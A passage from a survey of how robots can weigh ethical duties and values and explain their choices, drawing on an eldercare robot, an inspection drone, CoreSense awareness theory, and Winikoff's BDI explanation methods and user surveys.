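A decision tree, learned from examples that the project's ethicist supplied, then scores every action on seven duties. A score of 1 means that the action somewhat satisfies the duty, 2 means that it strongly satisfies it, and −1 and −2 mean that it violates it. These scores form the *action matrix*. The table omits two duties, preventing long immobility and avoiding a lack of interaction, because every action scores zero on them in this situation.

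| Action | Honour commitments | Stay ready | Prevent harm | Do good | Respect autonomy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Charge | 0 | 1 | −1 | −1 | 0 |
| Remind | −1 | −1 | −1 | −1 | 0 |
| Engage | 0 | −1 | −1 | −1 | 0 |
| Warn | 0 | 0 | 1 | −1 | −1 |
| Notify | 0 | 0 | 1 | −1 | −2 |
| Seek task | 0 | −1 | −1 | 1 | 0 |

The agent compares actions in pairs rather than adding up the rows, which would leave charging, warning and seeking a task tied at −1. It uses a *principle* that the developers derived with a program called GenEth. Ethicists give GenEth cases with two possible actions and say which is ethically preferable, and the method uses only cases on which they agree. GenEth then looks for clauses, each of which sets a minimum difference between the two actions for every duty. It starts with every minimum as low as possible and raises selected ones until no action that the ethicists judged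 worse satisfies any clause, while every action they judged preferable still satisfies at least one.

For the eldercare robot this produced ten clauses. If w(d) is the first action's score on duty d minus the second action's score, and u(d) is the minimum in clause u, then

the first action is preferable if, for some clause u, w(d) ≥ u(d) for every duty d

The seventh clause, the most influential in the example, requires the first action to be at least one point better than the second at preventing harm. The first action may be up to one point worse on commitments and up to two points worse on doing good, but no worse on immobility. The other minimums are −4, the lowest difference the scores allow, so readiness, interaction and autonomy have no effect.

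Under this clause, warning ranks above both charging and seeking a task because it scores two points higher than either on preventing harm, even though it scores two points lower than seeking a task on doing good. Warning and notifying differ only in autonomy, where warning scores one point higher, so the fifth clause ranks it above notifying. The full order from best to worst is warning, notifying, seeking a task, charging, engaging and reminding, so the robot warns the patient.

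In this situation a weighted sum could have reached the same choice by counting harm double. But Liao and colleagues argue that combining duties probably requires a nonlinear method, and the clauses of their principle support this. If one action does one point more good than another but leaves the robot two points less ready, the principle favours the action that does more good. If the differences double to two points and four, it favours the action that keeps the robot readier. No set of fixed weights can produce both results, because the same action would still score higher after both differences doubled. The pattern makes sense because a robot can spare some charge to help someone, but can't help anyone once its battery is flat.

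When one action leads by two points on good and the other by three on readiness, one clause of the principle favours the first action and another favours the second, so the agent treats neither as preferable. The scores in the paper's second situation, where the battery is low, create this tie between charging and seeking a task. Liao and colleagues carry over the rules from the first situation and do not mention the tie. It does not change the agent's choice, because warning still ranks above both, but it shows that a principle learned from cases can fail to rank two actions when no case covered that comparison.

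### How the robot justifies the warning

The original agent had explicit duties and scores but could not explain its behavior. Liao and colleagues had to write out its knowledge in a form suited to formal argumentation, in which a program builds arguments from assumptions and works out which ones hold up against counterarguments.

Each action that satisfies at least one duty gets an argument, such as "if the consequences of warning are acceptable, the robot should warn." Reminding and engaging satisfy no duty here, so they get none. The principle then supplies arguments that attack these. For example, given the seventh clause and the consequences of warning, the consequences of charging are not acceptable, which attacks the argument for charging. The example has four arguments for actions and six attacking ones. Nothing attacks the argument for warning, so it stands, and its attacks defeat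 the arguments for the other three actions.

The program can use this structure to explain that the robot did not charge because preventing harm, even with some loss of autonomy, outweighed staying ready. The duty to do good does not affect the explanation, since both actions violate it equally. Liao and colleagues prove that an action is accepted in the argumentation exactly when it is one of the agent's own solutions. The justification therefore cannot favour an action that the agent would have ranked below another, and it relies on the same scores and clauses as the choice.

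The same method applies to conflicting perceptions. In the second situation, the robot's sensors report that the battery is low, fully charged and abnormal. "Fully charged" counts against "low" only if the battery is normal, so the program accepts "low" and can output the reason.

Duty vectors make it easy to explain which considerations favoured which action and by how much. They also give people who object something specific to dispute. For example, under the seventh clause, the robot will accept any loss of autonomy for a one-point advantage in preventing harm, as long as the other three limits hold. A patient who strongly values making her own decisions might reject that clause if she saw it.

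The robot can't explain why reminding the patient again counts as violating the duty to prevent harm, because that score comes from the decision tree. It also can't identify the case that led to the seventh clause. Liao and colleagues leave linking the principle to its cases for future work. They also report no test with patients or carers, who would need the vectors and clauses in plain language.

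### Values tied to measurements

A program can do little with a label such as "prevent harm" until someone specifies how to measure it. *A Computational Framework for Human Values* (Osman and d'Inverno, 2023) proposes doing this with a *value taxonomy*, a graph V = (N, E, I). N is a set of nodes, E is the set of links from general ideas to more specific ones, and I is the importance of each node. Nodes at the top have abstract labels, such as fairness, and some of the nodes at the bottom are properties that a program can check.

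One example is uHelp, an app through which people find help with everyday tasks. A community of single mothers understood fairness as a balance between asking for help and giving it. A community supporting older people rejected this definition because many of its members needed help and could not offer any. It defined fairness instead as spreading the work evenly among the volunteers. The taxonomy keeps both meanings under the same label, and each community gives zero importance to the meaning it doesn't use.

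The importance of a general node is an average of the importance of the nodes beneath it. To judge how well some behaviour fits the values, the program multiplies the importance of each property by the degree to which the behaviour satisfies it, adds up the results and divides by the number of properties. In the worked example, balanced give and take has importance 1 and satisfaction 0.5, and even workload has importance 0.5 and satisfaction 0.9:

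(1 × 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.9) / 2 = 0.475

The highest possible score with these weights is 0.75, so 0.475 is a better result than it looks. Because the calculation is a weighted sum, a high score on one property can make up for a low score on another. Osman and d'Inverno also allow for other designs. People can rank properties by importance instead of giving each a number, which some find easier, and a property can apply to an action itself, as in "lying is never acceptable".

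For a drone, the taxonomy might place "stay five metres from people" and "keep enough charge to land" under safety, and "store no faces" under privacy. If someone asks why the drone stays five metres away, the program can go up a level and answer that the distance is for people's safety, a reason that a bare weight doesn't provide. However, the calculation uses only the properties at the bottom level. Osman and d'Inverno acknowledge that a machine might need only these to behave in line with the values, and they defend the upper levels mainly as a help to people deliberating about values. An answer that cites safety would therefore give the designers' reason for the rule, not one the drone used.

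A property can also fail to capture the value it is supposed to measure. Osman and d'Inverno imagine a community with a rule that compares the help people request with the help they have given. Some members volunteer but are never picked, so the rule stops them from asking for help. The community then adds a property that counts offers instead. The paper's formula for balanced give and take is an unintended example of the same problem, because as printed it is satisfied when requests exceed offers, the opposite of what the text describes. A reader can catch this error because the property is written down, while in a learned score it could go unnoticed for years.

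### Whose values the robot stores

Somebody has to fill in all four forms. Osman and d'Inverno describe three arrangements: the company that makes an assistive robot might set its values in advance, an elected board of doctors might agree on them for a hospital, or the users of an app might vote. Ethicists supplied the judgements for the eldercare robot, and the patient had no say in how much the patient's autonomy, one of the seven duties, counts.

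The drone's owner, the worker below it and the aviation regulator are likely to disagree. The owner pays for photographs, the worker wants nothing overhead, and the regulator wants a rule it can enforce on every operator. Osman and d'Inverno suggest combining individual values through negotiation or formal voting methods. They cite work that can aim for the greatest total benefit or the fairest result, but choosing between those aims is itself a value judgement. Averaging is especially awkward here because it can produce a figure that nobody holds. If the owner gives the worker's privacy an importance of 0.2 and the worker gives it 1, the average is 0.6.

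The way each party's values are represented can reflect that party's standing. The regulator's demands suit hard limits, because no survey, however large, should let an owner override the law. The owner's preferences suit weights within those limits. The worker's interests are the hardest to represent, since bystanders change from one flight to the next and seldom help set up a mission. Unless the designers consult people like the worker beforehand, their interests are represented only through the regulator's rules or the owner's goodwill.

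A robot explaining a decision should therefore say whose value determined it. Osman and d'Inverno attach a holder to each taxonomy, so a program could keep the owner's values separate from the regulator's and name the right holder. "The law forbids flying over people" and "the owner ranks people's safety above coverage" could justify the same detour, but the second is the only one an operator can ask the owner to reconsider.

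## How a robot judges a situation by its mission and values

A drone's ranking of values affects a flight only when the drone applies it to a particular worker, wind and battery level. The fullest account of how a robot could do this comes from the Madrid group that leads CoreSense, in papers from 2007, 2012 and 2024. In the two older papers, a machine is aware of something only if it works out what that thing implies for its values. The 2024 paper, written partly for CoreSense, defines its terms more carefully, but none of its definitions mentions value.

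### Acting on a prediction

Sanz, López and colleagues (2007), in *Principles for consciousness in integrated cognitive control*, begin with control engineering. Most controllers measure the difference between the result and the target and then correct it. This is simple and robust, but the correction always comes late because it can only start after an error occurs. A drone that steered away from people only after drifting over one would be little use to the worker. To act in time, it needs a model it can use to predict events.

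In the paper's sense, system A is a model of system B if the consequences within A correspond to those within B. The drone's battery model is good, then, if whenever it predicts twelve more minutes of flight, the drone gets about twelve. No model is perfect, so industrial controllers usually combine prediction with feedback. The drone would likewise plan for the expected wind and correct for gusts as they came.

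Sanz and colleagues also argue that a system performs best when it acts on a single model of its task, its environment and itself. Whether the drone can reach the tenth joint depends on the joint's location, the wind strength and the remaining charge, so a planner that lacked information about any of these would get the answer wrong. They say the task is generally the easiest part to model, except when the owner describes it in natural language. That seems optimistic, because task descriptions often omit the expected performance.

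On this account, perception means continuously updating the single model from sensor data. A robot can therefore sense something without perceiving it. If the drone's camera records a warm shape but its software fails to place the shape on the map, the drone plans as if nobody were there.

### Meaning as a sorting of futures

Besides an up-to-date model, the drone needs a way to judge what matters. The 2007 paper adds a "value system" for this purpose and treats it as the main difference between perceiving something and being aware of it. The system predicts what could follow from the present state, and a value function sorts the predicted futures into classes. Sanz and colleagues call this sorting the *meaning* of the new information. A system is aware if it keeps sorting futures as its model changes, and self-aware if the model also covers the system itself. The sorting can extend to the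 past, so a self-aware robot could work out how far its own actions had led to the present state, which would be useful in a debriefing.

*Consciousness, Action Selection, Meaning and Phenomenic Anticipation* (Sanz, Hernández and Sánchez-Escribano, 2012) applies the idea to choosing an action. At time t₀ a system has several possible actions, each of which would send it along a different trajectory x(t) through its possible states. New information has meaning for the system if it changes which trajectories are better and which are worse. The direct route is among the better trajectories until the drone detects the worker, and then it is among the worse ones. A patch of moss on the same pipe would have no meaning for the drone, because it wouldn't make any route better or worse.

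The 2012 paper also treats value as something that accumulates along a trajectory. The paper puts this only in words, but as a formula the worth of action a would be roughly

W(a) = ∫ v(xₐ(t)) dt, from t₀ to T

where xₐ(t) is the predicted trajectory after action a, v is the value of being in a given state at one moment, and T is how far ahead the system looks. Designers would have to be careful with this in a case like the drone's. On the direct route, the drone is above the worker for perhaps three seconds of a ten-minute flight. Unless v falls very steeply during those seconds, ten minutes of useful photography will swamp them.

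Sorting futures into classes is also not quite enough to choose between them. If the detour and the early return both count as good, the drone still has to pick one. The papers do not specify how many classes there should be, where the borders lie, or how a value function should combine considerations such as safety and coverage.

Both papers present this scheme as a theory of consciousness. In the 2012 version, the values are anticipated experiences, and a well-designed machine "shall feel pleasure based on a projection of ours." The drone can use the scheme without anyone settling whether it feels anything. Sanz and colleagues point out that the scheme resembles model predictive control, a method engineers already use in industrial plants and aircraft. The controller predicts the consequences of possible actions, scores them with a cost function, carries out only the first step of the best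 plan, and starts again.

### The owner's values and the worker

In the 2012 paper, Sanz and colleagues say clearly that a robot should use its owner's values. But a machine can pursue only the goals that its designers have built into it, and the translation from the owner's goals can go wrong. They mention two machines that do exactly what somebody specified: a pump that keeps pumping petrol through a broken pipe and an oven that keeps heating a chicken that is already cooked. To avoid such failures, they suggest, a machine should predict what its owner will experience and choose accordingly, which may require a detailed theory of the owner's mind.

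This would fix the oven but leave the worker dependent on the owner's goodwill. The theory allows designers to add terms to the value function for bystanders or the regulator, though the papers don't discuss this.

### The 2024 definitions

By 2024 the group had a shared vocabulary for its theory of awareness, though Sanz and colleagues present the definitions as initial concepts still under development. They apply Endsley's concept of situation awareness to the system itself and to its relation to the environment while it pursues an "externally imposed mission." The table paraphrases the main terms and adds examples from the drone.

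| Term | Definition | In the drone |
|---|---|---|
| Sensing | Getting information tied to an object | The camera records a warm, upright shape |
| Modelet | A partial model of some target | The shape's position and speed |
| Perceiving | Using a modelet to build sensor information into a model of the object | The shape becomes a person on the map |
| Model | An integrated set of modelets that can guide action | Map, wind, battery and route together |
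| Engine | A set of operations on a model | The program that simulates routes |
| Exerting a model | Drawing inferences from it that match the real object | The drone infers that the worker will stay put, and the worker does |
| Understanding | Making a modelet exertable, for example by integrating it into the model and activating engines | The worker's position now affects the simulated routes |
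| Mission understanding | Being able to derive valid results that help fulfil the mission | The drone works out that it has charge for eight joints |
| Awareness | "Real-time understanding of sensory flows" | The drone keeps all this current as readings arrive |

Under these definitions, understanding is relative to a set of inferences. The drone may understand its battery well enough to predict flight time but not a fire. Understanding also partly depends on being right, because only inferences that match the real object count. The drone therefore can't tell from its own reasoning alone whether it understands something. It would go through the same steps whether it inferred rightly or wrongly that the worker had left, but it would have exerted its model only if the inference was correct.

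No term in the table or the rest of the list covers value. The paper mentions value only in its rationale, where it lists axiology, the philosophy of value, as one of four branches of philosophy related to awareness. The 2007 and 2012 definitions required an aware system to evaluate its predictions, while the 2024 definition requires it to make correct predictions in real time.

Mission understanding is enough when the order already includes the relevant values, for example as a ban on flying over people. But the order may leave the drone to choose between the detour and an early return. The drone could correctly predict the results of both, and so have complete mission understanding in the 2024 sense, without any basis for preferring one.

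The same gap appears outside Madrid. *Awareness in Robots* (Sisman and Djedilbaev, 2025), a short review from CoreSense's sister project METATOOL, defines a robot's awareness as the ability to perceive its environment or itself and respond. It uses "synthetic awareness" for a robot's ability to predict the outcomes of its actions. It says that a robot can recognise the importance of data, but doesn't explain what makes anything important.

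CoreSense may have filled the gap elsewhere. The final version of its *Theory of Understanding* was due in September 2026, but the CORDIS entry describes it only as a formalization of the theory and does not mention values, so it is unclear whether the full text defines them. The 2024 paper describes the formal work under way as an ontology in higher-order logic and an architecture in engineering modelling languages. Either could include a term for values, but a robot would still need a rule for using an ontology term to choose between actions.

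### From sensors to a choice

The 2012 paper divides the robot's activity into a five-step loop: collect, integrate, anticipate, decide and act. It gives no worked example, but the inspection drone can serve as one.

The drone *collects* its battery level, the wind speed and a camera image with a warm shape in it. It *integrates* these into its model, which now includes a person under the planned route and less charge than the plan assumed. It then *anticipates* by running the model forward for each option. The direct route would get all ten photographs, but it would pass over the worker and use nearly all the charge. The detour would get eight and avoid the worker. Flying home at once would get four and leave plenty of charge.

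The drone needs its values to decide. Suppose its developers have stored three, with weights that add up to 1: coverage (0.3), people's safety (0.5), and preserving the drone (0.2). The drone scores each predicted future on each value from 0 (worst) to 1 (best) and takes the weighted sum.

| Option | Coverage (0.3) | People's safety (0.5) | Preserving the drone (0.2) | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
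| Direct route | 1.0 | 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.50 |
| Detour | 0.8 | 1.0 | 0.7 | 0.88 |
| Return | 0.4 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 0.82 |

The detour's total is 0.3 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 1.0 + 0.2 × 0.7 = 0.88, which is the highest, so the drone *acts* by taking it. The loop then begins again with new readings.

The five steps come from the Madrid group, as does the idea that a value function imposed from outside evaluates the predicted futures. The rest is a reconstruction, since the group's papers do not split value into coverage, safety and the drone's survival, assign weights to these, or add up scores. In the 2012 diagram of the loop, the agent decides by "phenomenal value and constraints," so a designer could treat safety as a constraint instead of a weighted value and stay just as close to the theory.

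The meaning of the worker can now be calculated. If the path were clear, the direct route would score 1.0 on safety and 0.90 in total, slightly ahead of the detour. Detecting the worker lowers that total to 0.50 and leaves the other two totals unchanged. In the older papers' terms, this drop is the meaning of the detection to this drone. If a second drone gave safety a weight of zero, the same detection would change none of its totals and so would mean nothing to it, even though it perceived the worker equally well.

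The drone doesn't have to do all this arithmetic on every flight. Sanz and colleagues allow designers to merge a model and the program that runs it into a simpler component, such as a rule that triggers a detour whenever a person is below. The merged component is faster, but it lacks the explicit model that a robot could use for many purposes. One of those purposes would be explanation, since a drone with only the rule has no totals to report.

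### When the model is wrong

The drone can apply its values correctly and still endanger the worker. If the camera misses the worker, the drone scores the direct route at 0.90 and the detour at 0.88, so it flies straight over the worker. Its weights have not changed, and people's safety still has the largest one. An accurate explanation of this choice would be that the drone detected nobody on the direct route.

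The worker can be missing from the drone's model for several reasons. The camera may not pick up the shape, or the software may not add it to the map. Sanz and colleagues also warn of "ontological blindness," meaning that a system can perceive only what its model has categories for. If the drone's model has a category for obstacles but none for people, the drone may correctly detect the worker as an obstacle twelve metres below its flight path, where an obstacle is no threat to the drone.

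Attention is another weak point because a drone can't process all its sensor data. Under the 2012 principles, it allocates its limited computing power to perform the task as well as possible. If the task is photographing joints, the drone may study the pipe closely and barely look at the ground. To protect bystanders, designers would have to let the drone's values guide where it looks as well as what it does afterwards.

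A robot can also lose track of uncertainty when it builds its model of the situation. If the camera software gives a 40% chance that the shape is a person and a 60% chance that it is a tarpaulin, and the drone keeps these figures, the expected safety score of the direct route is 0.4 × 0.2 + 0.6 × 1.0 = 0.68. The route's total is then 0.74, and the drone takes the detour. But if the software records a person only when the chance is above 50%, the model contains no person, the direct route gets its full 0.90, and the drone flies over the shape, even though the sensor data and the values are the same.

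A drone that keeps the figure will still accept a small risk to people to get photographs. If p is the chance that a person is there, the direct route's total is 0.90 − 0.4p, which is higher than the detour's 0.88 whenever p is below 0.05.

A robot might do better if it kept track of what it doesn't know. *Causal-based approaches to explain and learn from self-extension* (2026), a review of how robots explain events and learn from them, quotes Wyatt's definition, under which a system has self-understanding if it explicitly represents gaps in its own knowledge. A drone that did this would mark the ground behind a storage tank as unseen, and could then tilt its camera or climb for a better view before choosing a route. With an ordinary map that showed no person, it would have no reason to check.

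The drone's forecasts can be wrong even when it perceives everything correctly. The detour's score of 0.7 for preserving the drone depends on the wind staying as it is. If the wind is about to strengthen, the right score might be 0.3, which would lower the detour's total to 0.80. That is below the 0.82 for flying home, so the drone should have turned back. Repeating the loop limits the damage by letting the drone change its plan, but only if it notices the stronger wind while it still has enough charge to get home. The error may also affect other scores, since a drone that comes down unexpectedly could hit someone.

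### Thórisson's tests of understanding

The Madrid definitions require correct inferences but do not include a procedure for checking whether a robot makes them. Thórisson, Kremelberg and colleagues, in *About Understanding*, a 2016 paper by researchers in Iceland and Switzerland, provide something closer to an exam. Understanding here is a matter of degree. It depends on how many of a phenomenon's relevant parts and relations an agent's models include, and how accurately. To find out, one can test whether the agent can

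1. predict the phenomenon,
2. achieve goals with respect to it,
3. explain it,
4. re-create it, for example by producing a working model.

The tests get harder because an agent can pass the easier ones with less understanding. It can often predict from correlation alone, as when a drone learns that its battery fails sooner on days when the trees are bending. To achieve a goal, it has to know which things it can change and what they cause, because holding the trees still would not make the battery last longer. Even then, it may succeed through a trick without knowing why the trick works. Thórisson and colleagues therefore want all four tests, and warn that an assessment that omits some risks finding understanding where there is none.

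By "explain" they mean representing the phenomenon's parts and causes correctly, which is nearer to diagnosis than to answering an operator's question.

This account of meaning resembles the one in the Madrid papers, but it uses goals instead of value. An event has meaning for an agent if some of its implications bear on the agent's active goals, given what the agent knows and the situation it is in. For example, the announcement that a departure gate has closed means something different to a traveller who has passed through the gate than to one who is still outside. Events in a complex environment have far more implications than any agent can work out, so the agent has to limit how many it follows and how far.

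Under this account, the worker has meaning for the drone if one of the drone's goals is to keep clear of people. But the detour hinders another goal, photographing every joint, and the 2016 theory does not rank goals, so it cannot settle the conflict. A drone could pass all four tests on the worker, the wind and its own battery without preferring any option to another. In the earlier table, better understanding would make the scores more accurate but would not supply the weights.

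The theory has an advantage over Madrid's because its developers built a system on it and reported how the system performed. The system, AERA, learned to take part in a television-style interview by observing two people for 20 hours. It started with its basic sensation types, one top-level goal for the interviewer and four for the interviewee, and built models of what caused what. It then interacted with people for over 20 minutes and produced 73 utterances with four grammatical errors, all minor. Thórisson and colleagues found no errors in its other skills, which included taking turns, pointing, and working out what "it" or "that" referred to.

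These are good results for prediction and goal achievement, though they come from a single narrow task. Thórisson and colleagues consider explanation and re-creation only partially demonstrated. They base their case for explanation on the fact that AERA's models are open to inspection and directly represent causes, but they report no test in which AERA explained anything. AERA also never had to sacrifice one important goal for another in the interviews, so they provide no evidence about judging by values.

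### What CoreSense has reported

The Madrid group has less evidence of its own. In 2012 it was installing its architecture on a mobile robot called Higgs. A supervising program was meant to reconfigure the robot's control system whenever that system failed to produce the required behaviour, but the 2012 paper reports no trial. The 2024 paper suggests that robots' performance in real settings could test the theory of awareness, and CoreSense's three demonstrations were an opportunity to test it this way.

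The project's second periodic report on CORDIS covers October 2023 to March 2025 and mostly describes preparation. The partners had produced a first formal definition of understanding and a concept for the bottom layer of the architecture, and had analysed the capabilities the robots would need. They had also chosen the performance indicators for the factory, drone and social-robot testbeds. They wrote that it was "too early to talk about results that can have immediate impact." The report may understate their progress by March 2025, because it refers to the "first reporting period" and the end of the first year, and some of its text matches the earlier report almost word for word.

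By May 2026 the list of deliverables and publications on CORDIS was much longer. The deliverables included ontologies, software tools, a proof-of-concept module for modelling physics, and an extension to Vampire, an automatic theorem prover. The prover is meant to reason over the project's ontology, so it could eventually make the kind of inference that the 2024 definitions require. The publications, none of which mentions values in its title, included work on drones that replan their coverage of an area in flight, on robot localization, and on a formal proof of a result in pure mathematics.

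The same list contained a concept and requirements document for each of the three testbeds, but no results. In July 2026 SAM XL was still describing the factory demonstration in the future tense. No final results from any of the three seem to have appeared by early October 2026, a week after the project's planned end, though the final reports may yet contain them. Nobody has yet published a test of whether judging situations by its values helps a CoreSense robot make better choices or explain them better.

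## How an explanation is built from a decision

The inspection drone took the detour because it scored 0.88, ahead of the early return at 0.82 and the direct route at 0.50. An operator can't tell from these scores alone why two joints are missing from the survey. To explain this, a program needs a record of the decision. It then has to work out which alternative the operator has in mind, pick the factors that made the detour score higher, and put them into words.

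### Recording the decision

For the detour, a usable record would contain:

- what the drone believed at the time and how confident it was, including any forecasts it relied on
- the options it considered, and any that a limit ruled out
- each option's score on each value
- the weights, and who set them
- the option it chose

The drone has to save the record as it decides, because its battery estimate will be different a minute later and the owner may have changed the weights by the next day.

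Decisions by BDI agents are fairly easy to explain. According to Sado and colleagues, an explainable BDI agent typically logs all its earlier mental states and actions, and a program selects beliefs and goals from the log when someone asks for an explanation. Many other robots run behaviour trees, which arrange conditions and actions in branches that the robot checks repeatedly. *Temporal Counterfactual Explanations of Behaviour Tree Decisions* (Love, Andriella and Alenyà, 2025) describes a system that saves snapshots of the tree and of the robot's state while the tree runs. An algorithm builds a causal model that the system can use to answer questions afterwards. The snapshots would show which branch the robot took, but any ranking of values would probably be implicit in the order of the branches.

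### The Central Executive

A record can be incomplete if parts of the robot exchange information that the recorder never receives. *An Abstract Architecture for Explainable Autonomy in Hazardous Environments* (Luckcuck, Taylor and Farrell, 2022) proposes preventing this by sending all of the robot's information to a *Central Executive* with two parts. A BDI agent makes the high-level decisions, such as where to go next. An Explainer stores the sensor data, the beliefs the agent derived from them, and which plan the agent triggered and why.

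In one example, a rover patrols waypoints in a nuclear waste store and measures radiation. On its way from waypoint A to waypoint B, it detects an obstacle and goes to waypoint C instead. If the operator asks why it went to C and not B, the Explainer can cite the sensor reading, the rover's belief that there was an obstacle, and the rule against collisions. It could add a picture so that the operator can check whether the obstacle was real.

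The Explainer is also meant to answer questions about things the rover will not do. Suppose a safety inspector asks why the rover can't go to waypoint X. The Explainer tests that instruction on the agent without moving the rover, and finds that X is too close to a drum of waste on the map.

The architecture guarantees that the information is available to the Explainer. Because the decisions come from a BDI program, engineers can also prove properties of those decisions with a model checker, which examines every possible run of the program. For example, Luckcuck and colleagues mention the property that the agent will eventually believe it has reached its goal. This doesn't guarantee that the agent has actually reached it, since a rover with a bad map could form that belief in the wrong place.

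None of this guarantees that the robot has stored its values. The obstacle explains why the rover did not continue to B, but not why it chose C over going around the obstacle. The rover also has to avoid high-radiation areas "if it can", but the strength of this preference is not stated. The architecture has no separate place for the preference, so designers would have to build it into the plans they write before the mission.

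The design also has drawbacks. Sending everything through one component can slow the robot down, so Luckcuck and colleagues let other components communicate directly as long as the Central Executive gets the same information at the same time. This removes the delay but not the extra traffic, which is heavy when the data comes from a camera. Dry runs probably require changes to the agent's reasoning cycle. The design restricts machine learning to narrower jobs, such as recognising objects in images, so it excludes robots whose main decisions come from a learned model. Luckcuck and colleagues had not built the architecture when they described it, so they could not measure any of these effects.

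### Identifying the question

"Why did you take the detour?" doesn't say which alternative the operator has in mind. Researchers call that alternative the *foil*.

*Contrastive explanation* distinguishes two kinds of contrastive question. In one, the foil is hypothetical, as when an operator asks why the drone took a detour instead of keeping to the route. In the other, both cases happened, as when the operator asks why the drone took the detour today when it flew straight on Tuesday.

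The second kind requires records of both flights, and the answer may have nothing to do with values. If the weights were the same on both days but no worker was under the route on Tuesday, the direct route scored 0.90 that day and narrowly beat the detour. In that case, the worker alone explains the difference. If the worker was there on both days but the owner raised the weight on safety in between, the new weight explains the difference.

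A program can ask the operator to name the foil instead of guessing it. *Ex-Plan* (Davies and Esfandiari) does this for agents written in AgentSpeak, a language for BDI programs. The method takes an event and a foil, then reconstructs the decision from the agent's plans and a trace of its actions.

### Selecting reasons: the coffee example

*Why Bad Coffee?* (Winikoff, Dignum and Dignum, 2018) introduced the most fully developed method for selecting reasons that include values, and Winikoff, Sidorenko and colleagues extended it in a 2021 journal article with the same main title. In their example, Jo, an academic visiting another university, can get coffee in three places.

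| Source | Available if | Quality | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kitchen | Jo can get a staff card | Bad | None |
| Ann's office | Ann is in | Good | None |
| Shop | Jo has money | Very good | High |

The third attribute, distance, depends on where Jo starts. He cares most about quality, then cost, then distance, but this ranking doesn't determine every choice. Someone who prefers good coffee may still drink free coffee at the end of the month, when their salary has run out. In the terms used here, Jo's values stay the same while his valuing changes with the situation.

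The program stores Jo's options as a goal tree. "Get coffee" is at the top, the three sources are alternatives below it, and each source leads to a sequence of actions. To answer "why did you do A?", the program uses this tree and the list of actions that Jo has performed:

1. If Jo didn't do A, the question makes no sense and the program stops.
2. It collects the conditions that had to be true for Jo to do A. To pay at the shop, he needed money.
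3. It works through the tree and skips any branch in which Jo did nothing before A, since that branch could not have affected A.
4. Wherever Jo had a choice, it adds the condition that made his option possible and the conditions that ruled out other options. If other options were still possible, it adds that he preferred his own to them.
5. It adds any later action that A made possible, such as getting the coffee after paying.
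6. It adds the goals above A but leaves out those that only offered a choice. "Get shop coffee" is more informative than "get coffee".
7. If Jo tried another option first and failed, it reports the failure.

Suppose Ann is out, a staff card is available and Jo has money. The program explains that Jo went to the shop because he had money, Ann was not in her office, and he preferred the shop to the kitchen. If Ann is in, the program omits her whereabouts because they no longer rule out an option, and it explains that Jo preferred the shop to both her office and the kitchen. If he walked to Ann's office but she had just left for a meeting, the program includes the failed attempt.

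A second algorithm puts the reasons into English and can explain why one option was preferred. If quality matters most, the explanation for choosing the shop is that it has the best coffee and that quality is the most important attribute. If Jo chose the kitchen over the shop, the explanation is that the coffee was worse, despite the importance of quality, but the kitchen was cheaper and closer.

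In another example, quality and cost matter equally and Jo starts near the shop. The program's explanation includes the shop's better quality and shorter distance but omits its high price. A person asking about a trade-off would also want to know the price.

The method takes the preferences as given, so its answers are faithful only if the agent actually chose by them.

### Two surveys of preferred explanations

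The journal article summarises two surveys. In the first, 109 people recruited through Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks, read about one of three choices Jo might make and ranked five explanations of it. For the choice of Ann's office, one explanation gave only beliefs (Jo had no money and Ann was in), and another gave Jo's goal and one belief. A third gave a concrete valuing, that the coffee was better than the kitchen's and cheaper than the shop's. The fourth gave only an abstract valuing, "This is the best possible coffee available," and the fifth added that Jo had no money.

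The concrete valuing and the combination of valuing and belief did best overall. The abstract valuing did worst, except among people who read that Jo had gone to the shop, a choice it fitted. Calling the office's coffee the "best available" is puzzling when the shop sells better, but adding that Jo had no money explains it. The evidence for these two explanations is weaker in some groups than in others. Among people who read about the office, pairwise tests showed only that they beat the abstract valuing.

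In the second survey, which Winikoff and Sidorenko also published separately, 74 people imagined that a phone assistant had bought them a bus ticket when they usually walked or cycled home. Many of the people invited were students. Participants ranked five explanations with different combinations of beliefs, desires, valuings and links to later actions. The favourite contained a belief and a valuing. In the statistical model, including a valuing multiplied the odds that people would prefer an explanation by about 11, compared with 2.3 for beliefs and 1.7 for desires. Links reduced the odds by about two-thirds, but only the longest explanation contained any.

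The figure of 11 may be too high. Two of the explanations differed only in that one included the valuing, and the odds between them are about 4.7 in the survey's separate model of whole explanations. The valuing was also unusual because the assistant cited what it believed was most important to the user, which was getting home quickly. People might care less about hearing a drone owner's priorities. Still, the two surveys agree, and they are the best evidence so far that people want valuings in explanations.

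### Narrowing the answer to the foil

The original method gives a long answer to "why did you do A?" Winikoff (2026), in *Contrastive explanations of BDI agents*, uses the foil, the alternative named in the question, to filter that answer. In one example, the agent fetches its own staff card and gets coffee from the kitchen. A full explanation of why it fetched the card has six parts: it wanted kitchen coffee, it had a card of its own, a staff card was available, Ann was out, it preferred its own card to a colleague's, and it preferred the kitchen to the shop. If someone asks why it used its own card rather than a colleague's, the answer is only that it had its own card and preferred to use it. The filter removes the other four parts because they would also have been true if the agent had borrowed a card.

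The filter removes goals that the action and the foil share, along with the conditions for earlier actions, and keeps the factors that mattered where the two options diverged. In 1,000 randomly generated goal trees, contrastive explanations stayed about the same length once full explanations exceeded ten factors. When nobody names a foil, the program considers every valid one and keeps any factor relevant to at least one of them.

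Winikoff tested the answers on people who read about three actions by a pancake-making robot and three by a search-and-rescue drone. One group got full explanations, another got contrastive ones and a third got none. He received 161 responses and analysed 104, after excluding people who failed attention checks or gave inconsistent ratings of trust.

When all participants later compared the two versions, they preferred the contrastive answer in two scenarios, preferred the full answer in two others, and had no clear preference in the remaining two. Where they preferred the full answer, the contrastive one seems to address a question that few people would ask. In one case, the robot flips a pancake with a spatula, and the contrastive answer is that it has a spatula. This explains why it didn't toss the pancake in the air, but leaves out that the first side was ready. In the other, the drone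 has agreed to guide a rescuer but heads for a charging station because its battery is low. The contrastive answer is that it hadn't reached the station, which explains why it didn't start charging immediately but leaves out the low battery that made it leave the rescuer.

Contrastive explanations led to more trust than full ones. The median ratings for the two systems were 3.5 and 3.67 out of 5 with contrastive explanations, compared with between 3 and 3.2 with full ones. People who got no explanation fell in between, at 3.33 and 3.5, and neither kind of explanation did significantly better than none. In two scenarios, people who got no explanation were more confident that the system had acted correctly than people who got a full one. Winikoff suspects that long or complicated explanations put people off. This loss of confidence was a bad result because the systems in his scenarios deserved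 trust, but it could be a good result if a robot had made a mistake.

### The drone's two contrasts

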